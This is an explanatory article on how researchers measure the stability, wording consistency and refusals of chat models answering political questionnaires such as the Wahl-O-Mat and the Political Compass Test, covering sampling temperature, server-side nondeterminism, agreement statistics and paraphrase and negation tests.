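# Answer consistency and refusal in chat models on politically sensitive questions: measurement and interpretation

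## What happens when a chat model is given a political questionnaire

Chat models, of which ChatGPT is the best known, are programs that write a reply to whatever a user types. For several years researchers have given them political questionnaires, usually to learn which way their answers lean. Some answers change when the same question is asked again, and on some questions the model gives no answer that can be scored as a position. A leaning computed from unstable or missing answers may reflect the test as much as the model.

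### An audit with 38 German statements

The Wahl-O-Mat is a website where German voters compare their views with those of the parties. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models* (December 2025), Kurtulus and Kruspe gave its 38 statements for the 2025 federal election to three chat models (OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat and xAI's grok-3-mini). The prompt asked the models to reply only with agree, neutral or disagree. Kurtulus and Kruspe submitted the prompt for each statement 100 separate times, so each model gave 3,800 answers in each language. They set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 0, the least random value, and used the repeated prompts to detect any remaining variation.

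The gpt-3.5-turbo line dates from 2023, and all three models are far behind the systems in use at the end of 2026, so the audit does not provide rates for current products. It is useful for the pattern of problems it found.

Disagree was scored as 0, neutral as 1 and agree as 2, and an item's score was the mean over its 100 runs. Persistent refusals and nonsensical outputs were both coded as −1, which counted as a mismatch with every party. Readers therefore cannot tell from a −1 whether the model declined to answer or produced nonsense.

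| Model | Items with notable non-answers | Items with unusually variable answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | In English: turning asylum seekers back at the border. In German: federal powers over education, work permits for asylum seekers, student aid, the religious phrase in the constitution |
| DeepSeek | None | None |
| Grok | The religious phrase in the constitution, work permits for asylum seekers, strike rights | Similar themes, plus tariffs, debt, taxes, pensions and student aid |

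Grok's non-answers fell mainly on three items: whether Germany's constitution should keep the words "responsibility before God", whether asylum seekers should receive a work permit as soon as they apply, and whether the law should restrict strikes in critical infrastructure. The item on whether abortion in the first three months should remain punishable unless counselling precedes it caused little trouble, although one might have expected non-answers there. ChatGPT had trouble in German with the division of powers over schools, even though the subject is not taboo.

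The paper is inconsistent about whether Grok answered in German. According to the methods section, all three models answered in both German and English, but according to the limitations section, Grok answered only in English. Grok's party-agreement scores are all for English prompts, so the limitations section is probably right. If so, Grok received the items it failed on only in an English translation made for the study, not in their official wording.

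There are three competing explanations for missing or inconsistent answers. The developer, or a government with power over the developer, may have wanted the model to avoid certain questions. The cause may instead be the training data, in which people disagree about these matters or hardly discuss them, so that no answer is clearly more likely than the others. Or the test may be at fault, because the model failed to put an answer into the required form or the researchers' software failed to read an answer that was there.

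Authors often have to guess why a chat model hedges or refuses. Kurtulus and Kruspe write of "safety-driven hedging". *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which asked models for percentages on the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, also treats refusals as deliberate guardrails, but labels this a conjecture. Finding the actual reason requires knowing how a chat model arrives at an answer and who can intervene along the way.

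### From probabilities to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. A one-word reply such as "Agree" takes one or two rounds, while a paragraph takes a hundred or more.

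Temperature enters at the conversion. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *j*. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model gives "agree" a probability of 60%, "neutral" 30% and "disagree" 10%. Over many runs the answers will divide in about those proportions. At *T* = 0.5 the same scores yield roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. As *T* approaches 0 the leading token takes everything, and at 0 the software simply picks it each time.

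Even at temperature 0, 100 runs often don't give 100 identical answers, although in principle they should. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which traces most of this remaining variation to the load on the provider's servers. Providers process requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service, and a different batch size slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. These tiny differences can change an answer when two tokens are almost equally likely, or when the model writes a long text before it answers, since one changed token affects everything after it.

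Temperature 0 also hides how strongly a model prefers its answer. Rounding aside, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49% will answer "agree" every time, as will one that gives "agree" 99%. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of the answer options directly, which is possible with models whose weights are public. They tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families under 300 combinations of language, instructions and answer format. In the four largest models, the total variation in the political score stayed roughly constant as the temperature varied between 0 and 2. At high temperatures the variation appeared as a spread over the answer options, and at low temperatures as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. DeepSeek's consistency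 in the German audit could therefore reflect either a strong or a slight preference for its answers.

### What training and the product add

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, a developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue any document plausibly, and it may follow a political statement with an argument, a rebuttal or the next statement in a list. At this stage its probabilities reflect how people write about a subject, including what they disagree about and what they leave unsaid.

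Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers train it further on sample dialogues and on ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions, adopts a certain tone and declines some requests. Post-training can also affect the political content of its replies. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* compared models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and found that this tuning can change the direction of the measured bias.

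Two more layers, the system prompt and product filters, sit outside the trained model. The system prompt is text that the provider places before the user's message, normally hidden from the user, with instructions on style, tools or topics to avoid. The provider can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Product filters are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's reply and may block it, cut it off or replace it with a stock phrase. A researcher who collects answers automatically may not be able to tell a blocked reply from a refusal by the model.

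Outsiders often cannot tell which layer is responsible for a response. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, note that OpenAI announced before the 2024 US election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to express political preferences or recommend candidates. A developer could implement such an instruction through post-training, the system prompt or both.

How researchers access a model matters for the same reason. Kurtulus and Kruspe used the developers' programming interfaces, which usually leave out the consumer app's system prompt. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used the consumer apps, where the provider also chooses the model version and whether to add search results. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev had five chatbot configurations score 40 actions of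 US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. Three times in that period, a change to a service shifted the scores with little or no visible sign on the screen. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, reported a later knowledge cutoff on six days, and its answers differed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 responded much more neutrally on five days in the week before its successor was released. A study run only on those five days would have recorded a more cautious model than the one people used for the rest of the month.

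### Voting aids and the Political Compass

Most of this research borrows questionnaires written for people. A voting advice application compares a user's answers on policy with the parties' positions and shows which party comes closest. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has offered one, the Wahl-O-Mat, since 2002. It was used 26 million times before the 2025 election, according to bpb's press release *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). Each election gets its own set of statements, which ties the items to current disputes but makes audits based on different elections hard to compare.

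The Wahl-O-Mat gives users four buttons: agree, disagree, neutral and skip. The bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) excludes skipped statements from the calculation and gives double weight to those the user marks as important. The prompt in the German audit had no skip option. It was a forced choice, which demands one of a fixed set of answers and rules out comment or abstention. A voter with no opinion on the wording of the constitution can skip that item without penalty, but a model could only choose neutral or break the format, and breaking the format lowered its agreement with every party.

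The Political Compass Test, online since the early 2000s, is the other common instrument. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers combine into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and one for libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

The site does not publish its scoring formula, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a linear model to the results. In their reconstruction, 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. Economic items carry more than twice as much weight as social ones. On average, changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points for an economic item and the social score by 0.47 points for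 a social item.

This arithmetic assigns a position even to a model that ignores the content of the questions. If "strongly disagree" is listed first and a model always picks the first option, it scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which is clearly authoritarian. Random answers average out near the centre, so the coordinates alone do not distinguish a moderate respondent from one that is guessing.

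A model may refuse to answer even when the questionnaire has no neutral option. In *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, Hanna and Hanna (2026) put the 62 propositions to eleven newer models in French, with 20 runs for each model. They told the models to reply only with numbers and not to respond as a neutral observer. Most of the eleven gave much the same answers from run to run. A twelfth model, Anthropic's Claude, would not give the numbers despite several attempts, so they left it off their map. They rightly treat this refusal as a finding.

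### Three kinds of consistency

Writers on this subject use "stable" and "consistent" for several different properties. A single item from the Wahl-O-Mat, "A general speed limit should apply on all highways," is enough to show how these properties differ.

If a researcher submits the statement that highways should have a general speed limit 100 times in identical form and the model agrees 98 times, the model has high repeat stability, the property that the German audit was designed to observe. The researcher could then ask whether highways should remain free of a general limit. If the model also agrees with this 98 times in 100, its repeat stability is still high, but it lacks wording consistency, which means keeping the same position when the phrasing, language or answer format changes but the question does not. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists paraphrase, answer format and option order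 among the things that earlier studies found to shift a model's measured position.

The German audit contains an indirect check of this kind, because ChatGPT answered in two languages. It agreed with the Greens on 58% of the 38 items when prompted in English and 84% when prompted in German, which works out to 22 and 32 items, so at least ten of its final answers must have differed between the languages. Elsewhere in the paper, Kurtulus and Kruspe describe the English and German aggregates as similar, which is hard to reconcile with a change of this size.

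Coherence across issues is how well a model's answers to different items fit together. A model might consistently answer in favour of the speed limit, extra support for organic farming, and abandoning Germany's climate target. Each answer is stable, but the combination does not match a familiar political outlook. This is not necessarily a flaw, since many voters hold such mixtures of views, and someone can support a speed limit for road safety alone.

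Debevc and colleagues measured something close to coherence: the share of items on which a model's most probable answer pointed towards the libertarian left, the direction earlier studies had reported. A model that ignored the items' content would score 0.50, as the smallest Gemma model did. The largest scored 0.71 on economic items and 0.70 on social ones, so about three in ten of its answers still pointed the other way.

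Researchers can easily measure one of these properties and report another. Hanna and Hanna define ideological consistency as an identifiable orientation across questions, which is coherence, but they assess it by how much the answers vary over the 20 runs. By that measure, a model that gave the same incoherent mix of left-wing and right-wing answers in every run would count as perfectly consistent.

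Repeat stability, wording consistency and coherence do not make an answer correct or unbiased. A program that always ticked "strongly disagree" would be perfectly stable across repeats without making any political judgement. Wording consistency and coherence are harder to achieve by accident, but a model can give the same mistaken or one-sided answer however a question is phrased, and a partisan outlook may well be more coherent than a fair-minded one. An answer is also biased only relative to a stated reference, as Hanna and Hanna point out about positions on their own map. The centre of the Political Compass is a poor reference, since Debevc and colleagues see no reason to suppose that it marks the average public view in every society.

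## How to measure whether the same prompt gets the same answer

Repeat stability is the easiest of the three properties to test, because the researcher changes nothing between runs. The result still depends on what causes the variation, which statistic summarises it and how many runs there are.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

Most of the variation that chat app users see comes from sampling, the random draw of each token at temperatures above 0. A researcher who can fix the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, gets the same draws every time. A fixed seed does not remove the variation caused by the servers' arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

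Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the September 2025 analysis behind the batch-size explanation, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

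Thinking Machines Lab attributes different answers to the same prompt to changes in batch size, which alter the order in which numbers are added. Engineers often blame a race between the many cores of a graphics chip, where each core's number is added as soon as that core finishes. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for language models because repeating the same calculation on the same batch of requests gives results that match to the last digit.

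The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

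A one-word answer would have ended long before the point where the replies diverged. The count of 80 versions also overstates the variation that matters in political research, because two replies can differ in wording and take the same position. Researchers therefore have to reduce each reply to a position before they compare runs. This is trivial when the reply is a single letter, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out about multiple-choice tests. Free text has to be labelled by a human coder or by another language model (a "judge"), and any inconsistency in the labels adds to the measured instability.

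*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measures how close two tokens' scores must be for batch size to change which one a model picks. The paper compares 32,640 token choices that a very small Qwen model made when prompts were run alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of them, or 0.19%. In each case, the top two tokens' scores differed by less than 0.05, which corresponds to probabilities of about 51% and 49% if all other tokens have negligible probability. Repeating the run without batching changed nothing. Batching disturbed the scores eight times as much in bfloat16, a coarser number format in common use. In later experiments with that format, the median gap at a changed token was 0.125, or about 53% against 47%.

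Near-ties are vulnerable because of how scores are turned into probabilities. With two candidates, a small change in the gap between their scores shifts the leading token's probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that change. The same disturbance moves a probability of 50% about 25 times as far as a probability of 99%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed this pattern in four open models, with 50 runs per configuration on four kinds of chip. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly moved. The underlying disturbances were similar in all four models, so Fu and colleagues infer that when one model's output varies more than another's, the likely reasons are less decisive probabilities or longer answers rather than noisier arithmetic.

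Keeping the answer short does not protect against the effects of rounding differences when a model reasons first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in such models, minor rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought. Many current models also don't let researchers set the temperature to 0. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out the temperature setting whenever a model reasons first, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also instructs developers to omit the temperature, and thinking is always on in both models. Researchers using these systems observe the combined effect of sampling, rounding and varying chains of thought, and can measure it only by repeating the prompt.

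### Statistics for a single item

Suppose a researcher runs one item *n* times, and answer *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the results. Four statistics are in common use:

- the share of the most common answer, *M* = max *p*ᵢ
- the chance that two runs agree, *A* = Σ *p*ᵢ²
- the entropy in bits, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ
- the standard deviation, *s* = √(Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²), where *x*ᵢ is the number assigned to answer *i* and *x̄* is the mean

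If 70% of the runs give one answer and 30% another, *M* is 0.70. Two runs both give the first answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the second with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so *A* is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits. Entropy is 0 when every run agrees, 1 bit for an even split between two answers and 1.58 bits for an even split among three.

With few runs, Σ *p*ᵢ² slightly overstates agreement because it also pairs each run with itself. Counting only pairs of different runs corrects this: *A* = Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)], where *n*ᵢ is the number of runs with answer *i* and *n* is the total number of runs. A 7–3 split in ten runs gives 0.53, and a 70–30 split in a hundred gives 0.58.

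The table scores disagree as 0, neutral as 1 and agree as 2, as the German audit did.

| Answers in 100 runs | Mean | *M* | *A* | *H* (bits) | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 agree, 50 disagree | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70 agree, 30 neutral | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 70 agree, 30 disagree | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
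| 70 agree, 15 neutral, 15 disagree | 1.55 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

A model that always answers "neutral" and a model that alternates between "agree" and "disagree" both have a mean of 1, so item means alone cannot show which model is consistent. *M*, *A* and *H* distinguish the two, but they ignore the distance between answers, so a model that alternates between "agree" and "neutral" gets the same values as one that alternates between "agree" and "disagree". The standard deviation accounts for distance, but it assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. It also cannot include refusals, which *M*, *A* and *H* can treat as one more category.

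So no single statistic is enough. *A* is probably the easiest to explain, but the full counts for each item are better than any summary, because readers can compute all four statistics from them.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha summarises a whole questionnaire in one number. Social scientists devised it to test whether human coders agree, and here each run takes the place of a coder. The formula is

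α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two runs on the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two answers picked at random from all items and runs together. For unordered categories, disagreement is 0 when two answers match and 1 when they differ. The ordinal version, for ranked scales, counts a larger disagreement the more of the pooled answers lie between the two. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. An alpha of 0 means that two runs on the same item agree no more often than two answers picked from anywhere in the questionnaire.

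Because alpha divides by *D*ₑ, it depends on how varied a model's answers are across items. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each item in 90% of runs and the opposite answer in the other 10%. Two runs agree 82% of the time on every item, so *D*ₒ is 0.18. If the usual answer is "agree" on half the items and "disagree" on the other half, the pooled answers are evenly split, *D*ₑ is 0.50 and alpha is 0.64. If the usual answer is "agree" on every item, *D*ₑ is also 0.18 and alpha falls to 0, even though the model is just as repeatable. Anyone who reports alpha should therefore include the plain rate of agreement.

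### How many runs are enough

A small number of runs can easily miss an occasional different answer. If the chance of a different answer is *q* on each run, then *n* runs will all agree with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *q* that *n* identical answers cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Identical answers in a row | Chance of a different answer still possible |
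|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For a larger number of runs, *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*. If a model departs from its usual answer to an item in 5% of runs, twenty runs will all give the same answer 36% of the time. A list of questionnaire items that "never varied" in twenty runs may therefore include many that do vary.

When the answers vary, the precision of the measured split depends on the number of runs. The margin of error for a share *p* over *n* runs is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 70/30 split, this is 20 percentage points with twenty runs and 9 points with a hundred. If the true split is 60/40, the minority answer comes out ahead in about 13% of twenty-run tests and ties in another 12%. Ten or twenty runs are therefore a reasonable screening test for items whose answers vary a lot, but a claim that an answer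 is stable, or that a model never refuses an item, needs a hundred or more.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is doubtful at temperature 0. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same disturbances, which suggests that the chip used one of only a few fixed orders of addition. Texts of 512 tokens showed no disturbance at any batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed more than half of the token choices. They tested only one small model and one type of chip, and they warn against relying on these particular lengths. Still, a hundred requests sent within a minute of low traffic may repeat one calculation a hundred times, and the 3% limit would then apply only to that minute. For a commercial service, spreading the runs over several days and times of day gives a more representative estimate.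 It also reveals unannounced changes to the product, such as those Vasilyev recorded in consumer chatbots.

### What token probabilities add

Some interfaces return the probability of each candidate token along with the answer. If the answer is a single token, one request gives the shares *p*ᵢ directly, so the researcher can compute *M*, *A* and *H* without sampling error. That request would reveal an answer with a probability of 2%, which a hundred runs would miss about 13% of the time. Fu and colleagues suggest that one such request could indicate how vulnerable an output is to numerical noise.

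Probabilities also make results at different temperatures comparable. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, the temperature formula changes these to 98.6% and 1.4%. The chance that two runs agree rises from 58% to 97%, although the model's underlying preference is the same.

A researcher who uses token probabilities has to add together those of variants such as "Agree" and "agree", which may be different tokens. A refusal may also begin with a word like "I", which gives little indication of what follows. If the model reasons first, the probability of its final answer token applies only to the chain of thought that came before it. Another chain might lead to a different answer with equal confidence, so the researcher has to generate several chains and average the probabilities across them.

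Limited access to token probabilities is the larger obstacle. OpenAI makes them available, like the temperature setting, only when a model's reasoning is switched off, which is possible for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6 Astra. Models with public weights have no such restriction. For the leading commercial models, outsiders can still measure stability only by running the same prompt repeatedly.

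### Twenty runs of the Political Compass

Hanna and Hanna offer the fullest example of repeated runs on a political questionnaire. Their eleven entries include two versions of xAI's Grok and several of Meta's LLaMA. They used chat interfaces, partly through a third-party website, and do not report the temperature. Some services chose the model version automatically (the ChatGPT entry covers both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o), so part of the variation between runs could come from a change in model.

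For most of the models, the average position on both axes stabilized within five to ten runs. LLaMA 3.1 needed more runs on the economic axis, as did DeepSeek to a lesser degree. Scores varied much more between models than between runs, with differences between models accounting for 75% of the variance in economic scores and 82% in social scores.

The figures for individual items vary more. Qwen gave the same answer in all twenty runs on 53 of the 62 statements, ChatGPT on 30, DeepSeek on 20, LLaMA 3.3 on 11 and LLaMA 3.1 on 4.

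Hanna and Hanna write that all the models answered ten items identically, but their tables show that every item had variation in at least one of the eleven models. Answers were most consistent on four items, for which ten of the eleven models did not vary: whether one's own race is superior, whether abortion should always be illegal when the mother's life is not in danger, whether certain disabled people should be barred from having children, and whether anyone can be naturally homosexual. For the item about disabled people, the reported mean of 1.005, on a scale where 1 is "strongly disagree", implies that all but one of the 220 answers were "strongly disagree".

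Hanna and Hanna describe the themes of the most variable items as taxation, protectionism, multiculturalism and the role of the state, but their table puts the statement that protectionism is sometimes necessary among the ten least variable items. The statements with the most variable answers include those on a right to better medical care for people who can pay, private ownership of land, the idea that no people is more civilised than another, bottled drinking water, and public funding for broadcasters.

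The calculation pools the answers of all the models, so even this list does not show which items are unstable between runs. The medical-care item comes first, with a standard deviation of 1.06 on the four-point scale, but five models gave it the same answer in all twenty runs. Grok 4.2 strongly agreed, Gemini disagreed, and LLaMA 4, Mistral and Qwen strongly disagreed. Most of the spread on this item comes from disagreement between models rather than from changes between runs.

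Changes from run to run have to be examined separately for each model. For several items, only one set of answers fits the published mean and standard deviation. LLaMA 3.1, for example, strongly disagreed with "My country, right or wrong" in 12 runs, strongly agreed in 5, and gave answers in between in the other 3. ChatGPT agreed that land should not be a commodity in 11 runs and disagreed in 9. On the medical-care item, it disagreed in 11 runs and strongly disagreed in 9. The standard deviation is 0.51 for both ChatGPT items, but the model changed sides only on the land item. Studies that use a four-point scale should therefore also report how often a model switches between agreeing and disagreeing.

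#### One prompt for all 62 statements

Hanna and Hanna put the whole questionnaire into a single prompt and asked for 62 numbered lines. A model generates each answer with its earlier answers in context, so a different answer to an early statement can affect later ones. Twenty runs per model therefore yielded 1,240 answers but only twenty independent observations.

When a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, its answers can depend on each other, which affects how much the total score varies between runs. If items varied independently, the variance of the total would be the sum of the item variances, each multiplied by the square of the item's weight. When answers move together, the covariances have to be added. If a run starts slightly further to the left and stays there, the total varies more than the separate items would suggest. A model that can see its earlier answers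 may also stick to a pattern and look steadier than it would if each statement were submitted alone. These two effects cannot be separated with this design, which measures whether the completed questionnaire is repeatable. The German audit submitted every statement separately, so it measured whether each answer was repeatable.

#### A settled average with unsettled items

The averages settle early, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. A running average always settles, because the eleventh run can move it by only one eleventh of the difference between that run's score and the average of the first ten. The average would settle even if a model answered at random. With Debevc and colleagues' average item weights, the economic score from random answers would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points on a scale 20 points wide, yet the average of ten runs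 would usually lie within about 1.1 points of its long-run value.

ChatGPT gave more than one answer on 32 of the 62 statements and DeepSeek on 42, but a shift left on one item can also cancel out a shift right on another. Five to ten runs may be enough to place a model on the map, but they are too few to tell whether it has a stable position on abortion or taxes.

### A repeat test with simulated respondents

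*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, November 2026) avoided the problem of the shared prompt. Huang and Lee used 340 real respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They asked three models to predict each person's answers on whether vaccines are safe and how far the person trusted the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The prompt described the person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification and told the model to answer as that person. They sent each profile and question ten times, in separate requests, at temperature 0.2.

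| Model | Alpha, vaccine safety | Alpha, federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.600 | 0.769 |

These figures show whether the same *profile* gets the same answer, not how stable the models' own answers to political questions are. A description such as "45-year-old man, strong Republican" gives the model a cue that a bare question lacks, which may well make its answers more repeatable. The low temperature also increases repeatability.

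GPT-5.4-mini's low alpha on vaccine safety partly reflects how little its answers differed between profiles. Its most common answer was "agree" or "strongly agree" for each of the 340 profiles, and for 68% of them it was "strongly agree". If the individual runs were divided the same way, *D*ₑ would be about 0.44, and an alpha of 0.60 would mean that two runs on the same profile agreed about 83% of the time. The model would still be clearly less stable than the other two, but more stable than its alpha alone suggests.

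High repeatability did not make the predictions accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent, yet it predicted that 34% of the respondents would deny that vaccines are safe, when only 4% had. More runs would have given a more precise estimate of the model's prediction without correcting the error.

Huang and Lee also repeated part of the experiment one to two months later. Agreement with the real respondents' individual answers changed little, but the overall distribution of predictions on vaccine safety moved closer to the real one for GPT-5.4-mini and further away for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They cannot say whether the providers had updated the models or whether another batch of runs would have differed anyway. The requests used the same model names both times, so researchers need to record the date of every run as well as the model name.

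## Whether answers survive new wording, formats and languages

A model that answers the same prompt consistently may still change its answers when the prompt is reworded. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told 43 models to pretend to be American voters and asked them survey questions on gun control, healthcare and other policies. With the temperature at 0, repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, with a median kappa above 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). When they reworded the instruction but not the policy questions, average agreement with the original answers was only about 0.7, even among the 33 models that still took sides on at least half of the questions. For a model whose answers are evenly split between support and opposition, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15% of them changed.

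Repeating one prompt a hundred times cannot show whether a model's answers reflect a position or a habit, such as agreeing with any statement. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to change the prompt in ways that should either not affect the answer or reverse it.

### What each test changes

Suppose a model agrees with the item "A general speed limit should apply on all highways." If it has a settled position, it should respond to the other versions as follows.

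| Test | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "All highways should have a general speed limit." | Agree |
| Negation | "A general speed limit should not apply on all highways." | Disagree |
| Reversed meaning | "Highways should remain free of a general speed limit." | Disagree |
| Reordered options | "Disagree" comes first in the list instead of "agree" | Agree, even if its letter or number has changed |
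| Translation | The same statement in German | Agree |
| Open writing | "What do you think about a speed limit on highways?" | A text that favours the limit |

A model that is neutral on the original should be neutral in every row.

Answers to negated and reversed statements are harder to score than the table suggests. "Should not apply on all highways" can mean that no highway should have the limit, or only that some should be exempt. A reversed statement is often not the exact opposite of the original. For example, someone who wants to leave a tax alone will disagree with both raising it and lowering it. So a model that agrees with the original statement should disagree with the reversed one, but a model that disagrees with the original could consistently agree or disagree with the reversed one.

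A translation error may cause an answer to change when a question is asked in another language. If the model is asked to write freely instead of choosing an option, it may present both sides, which does not match an earlier "agree".

### Ceron and colleagues: pass or fail for each statement

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, combined most of these tests into a filter. They collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and produced three paraphrases, a negation and a reversed version of each. They tested all the statements in English translation. Six prompt templates asked for one of two answers, such as "agree" or "disagree", with no neutral option, and each template also appeared with the two answers swapped.

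Ceron and colleagues ran every prompt 30 times. They counted an answer as stable only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive answers excluded both 45% and 55%, which takes a majority of about 22 to 8. The answer then had to stay the same when the statement was paraphrased or the labels were swapped, and flip when the statement was negated or reversed. They drew conclusions about a model's politics only from statements that passed all the tests.

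They compared six models with six students on a sample of 50 statements. The last column of the table covers all 239 statements.

| Respondent | Kappa, paraphrase | Kappa, negation | Kappa, reversed meaning | Same answer under all six templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 36% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 67% |
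| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | not tested |

For a consistent model, kappa should be close to 1 on paraphrases and strongly negative on negation and reversal, which should flip the answer. Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but fell far short of them on negation. The two smallest models did no better than random answers on negation and reversal. A paraphrase test alone is weak evidence of consistency because a model that agrees with everything would pass it.

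Part of the gap between the models and the students may come from the statistic. A respondent who agrees with half of the original statements and reverses every answer gets a kappa of −1. One who agrees with 80% and reverses every answer gets only −0.47, because the two sets of answers would match less often by chance. Most of the models tended to agree. The six models are several generations old, so the figures are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current systems.

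### Moore and colleagues: the distance between answers

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) measured how much answers change rather than grading consistency as pass or fail. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

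For multiple-choice questions they read the probability that the model gave to each option. The difference between two such sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ) / 2

With more than two versions of a question, they looked for the central distribution that lies closest to all of them and averaged the distances from it. A score of 0 means that every version got the same probabilities. With two options the maximum is about 0.46, for a model that is certain of "supports" on one version and certain of "opposes" on the next. (That maximum matches the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms.)

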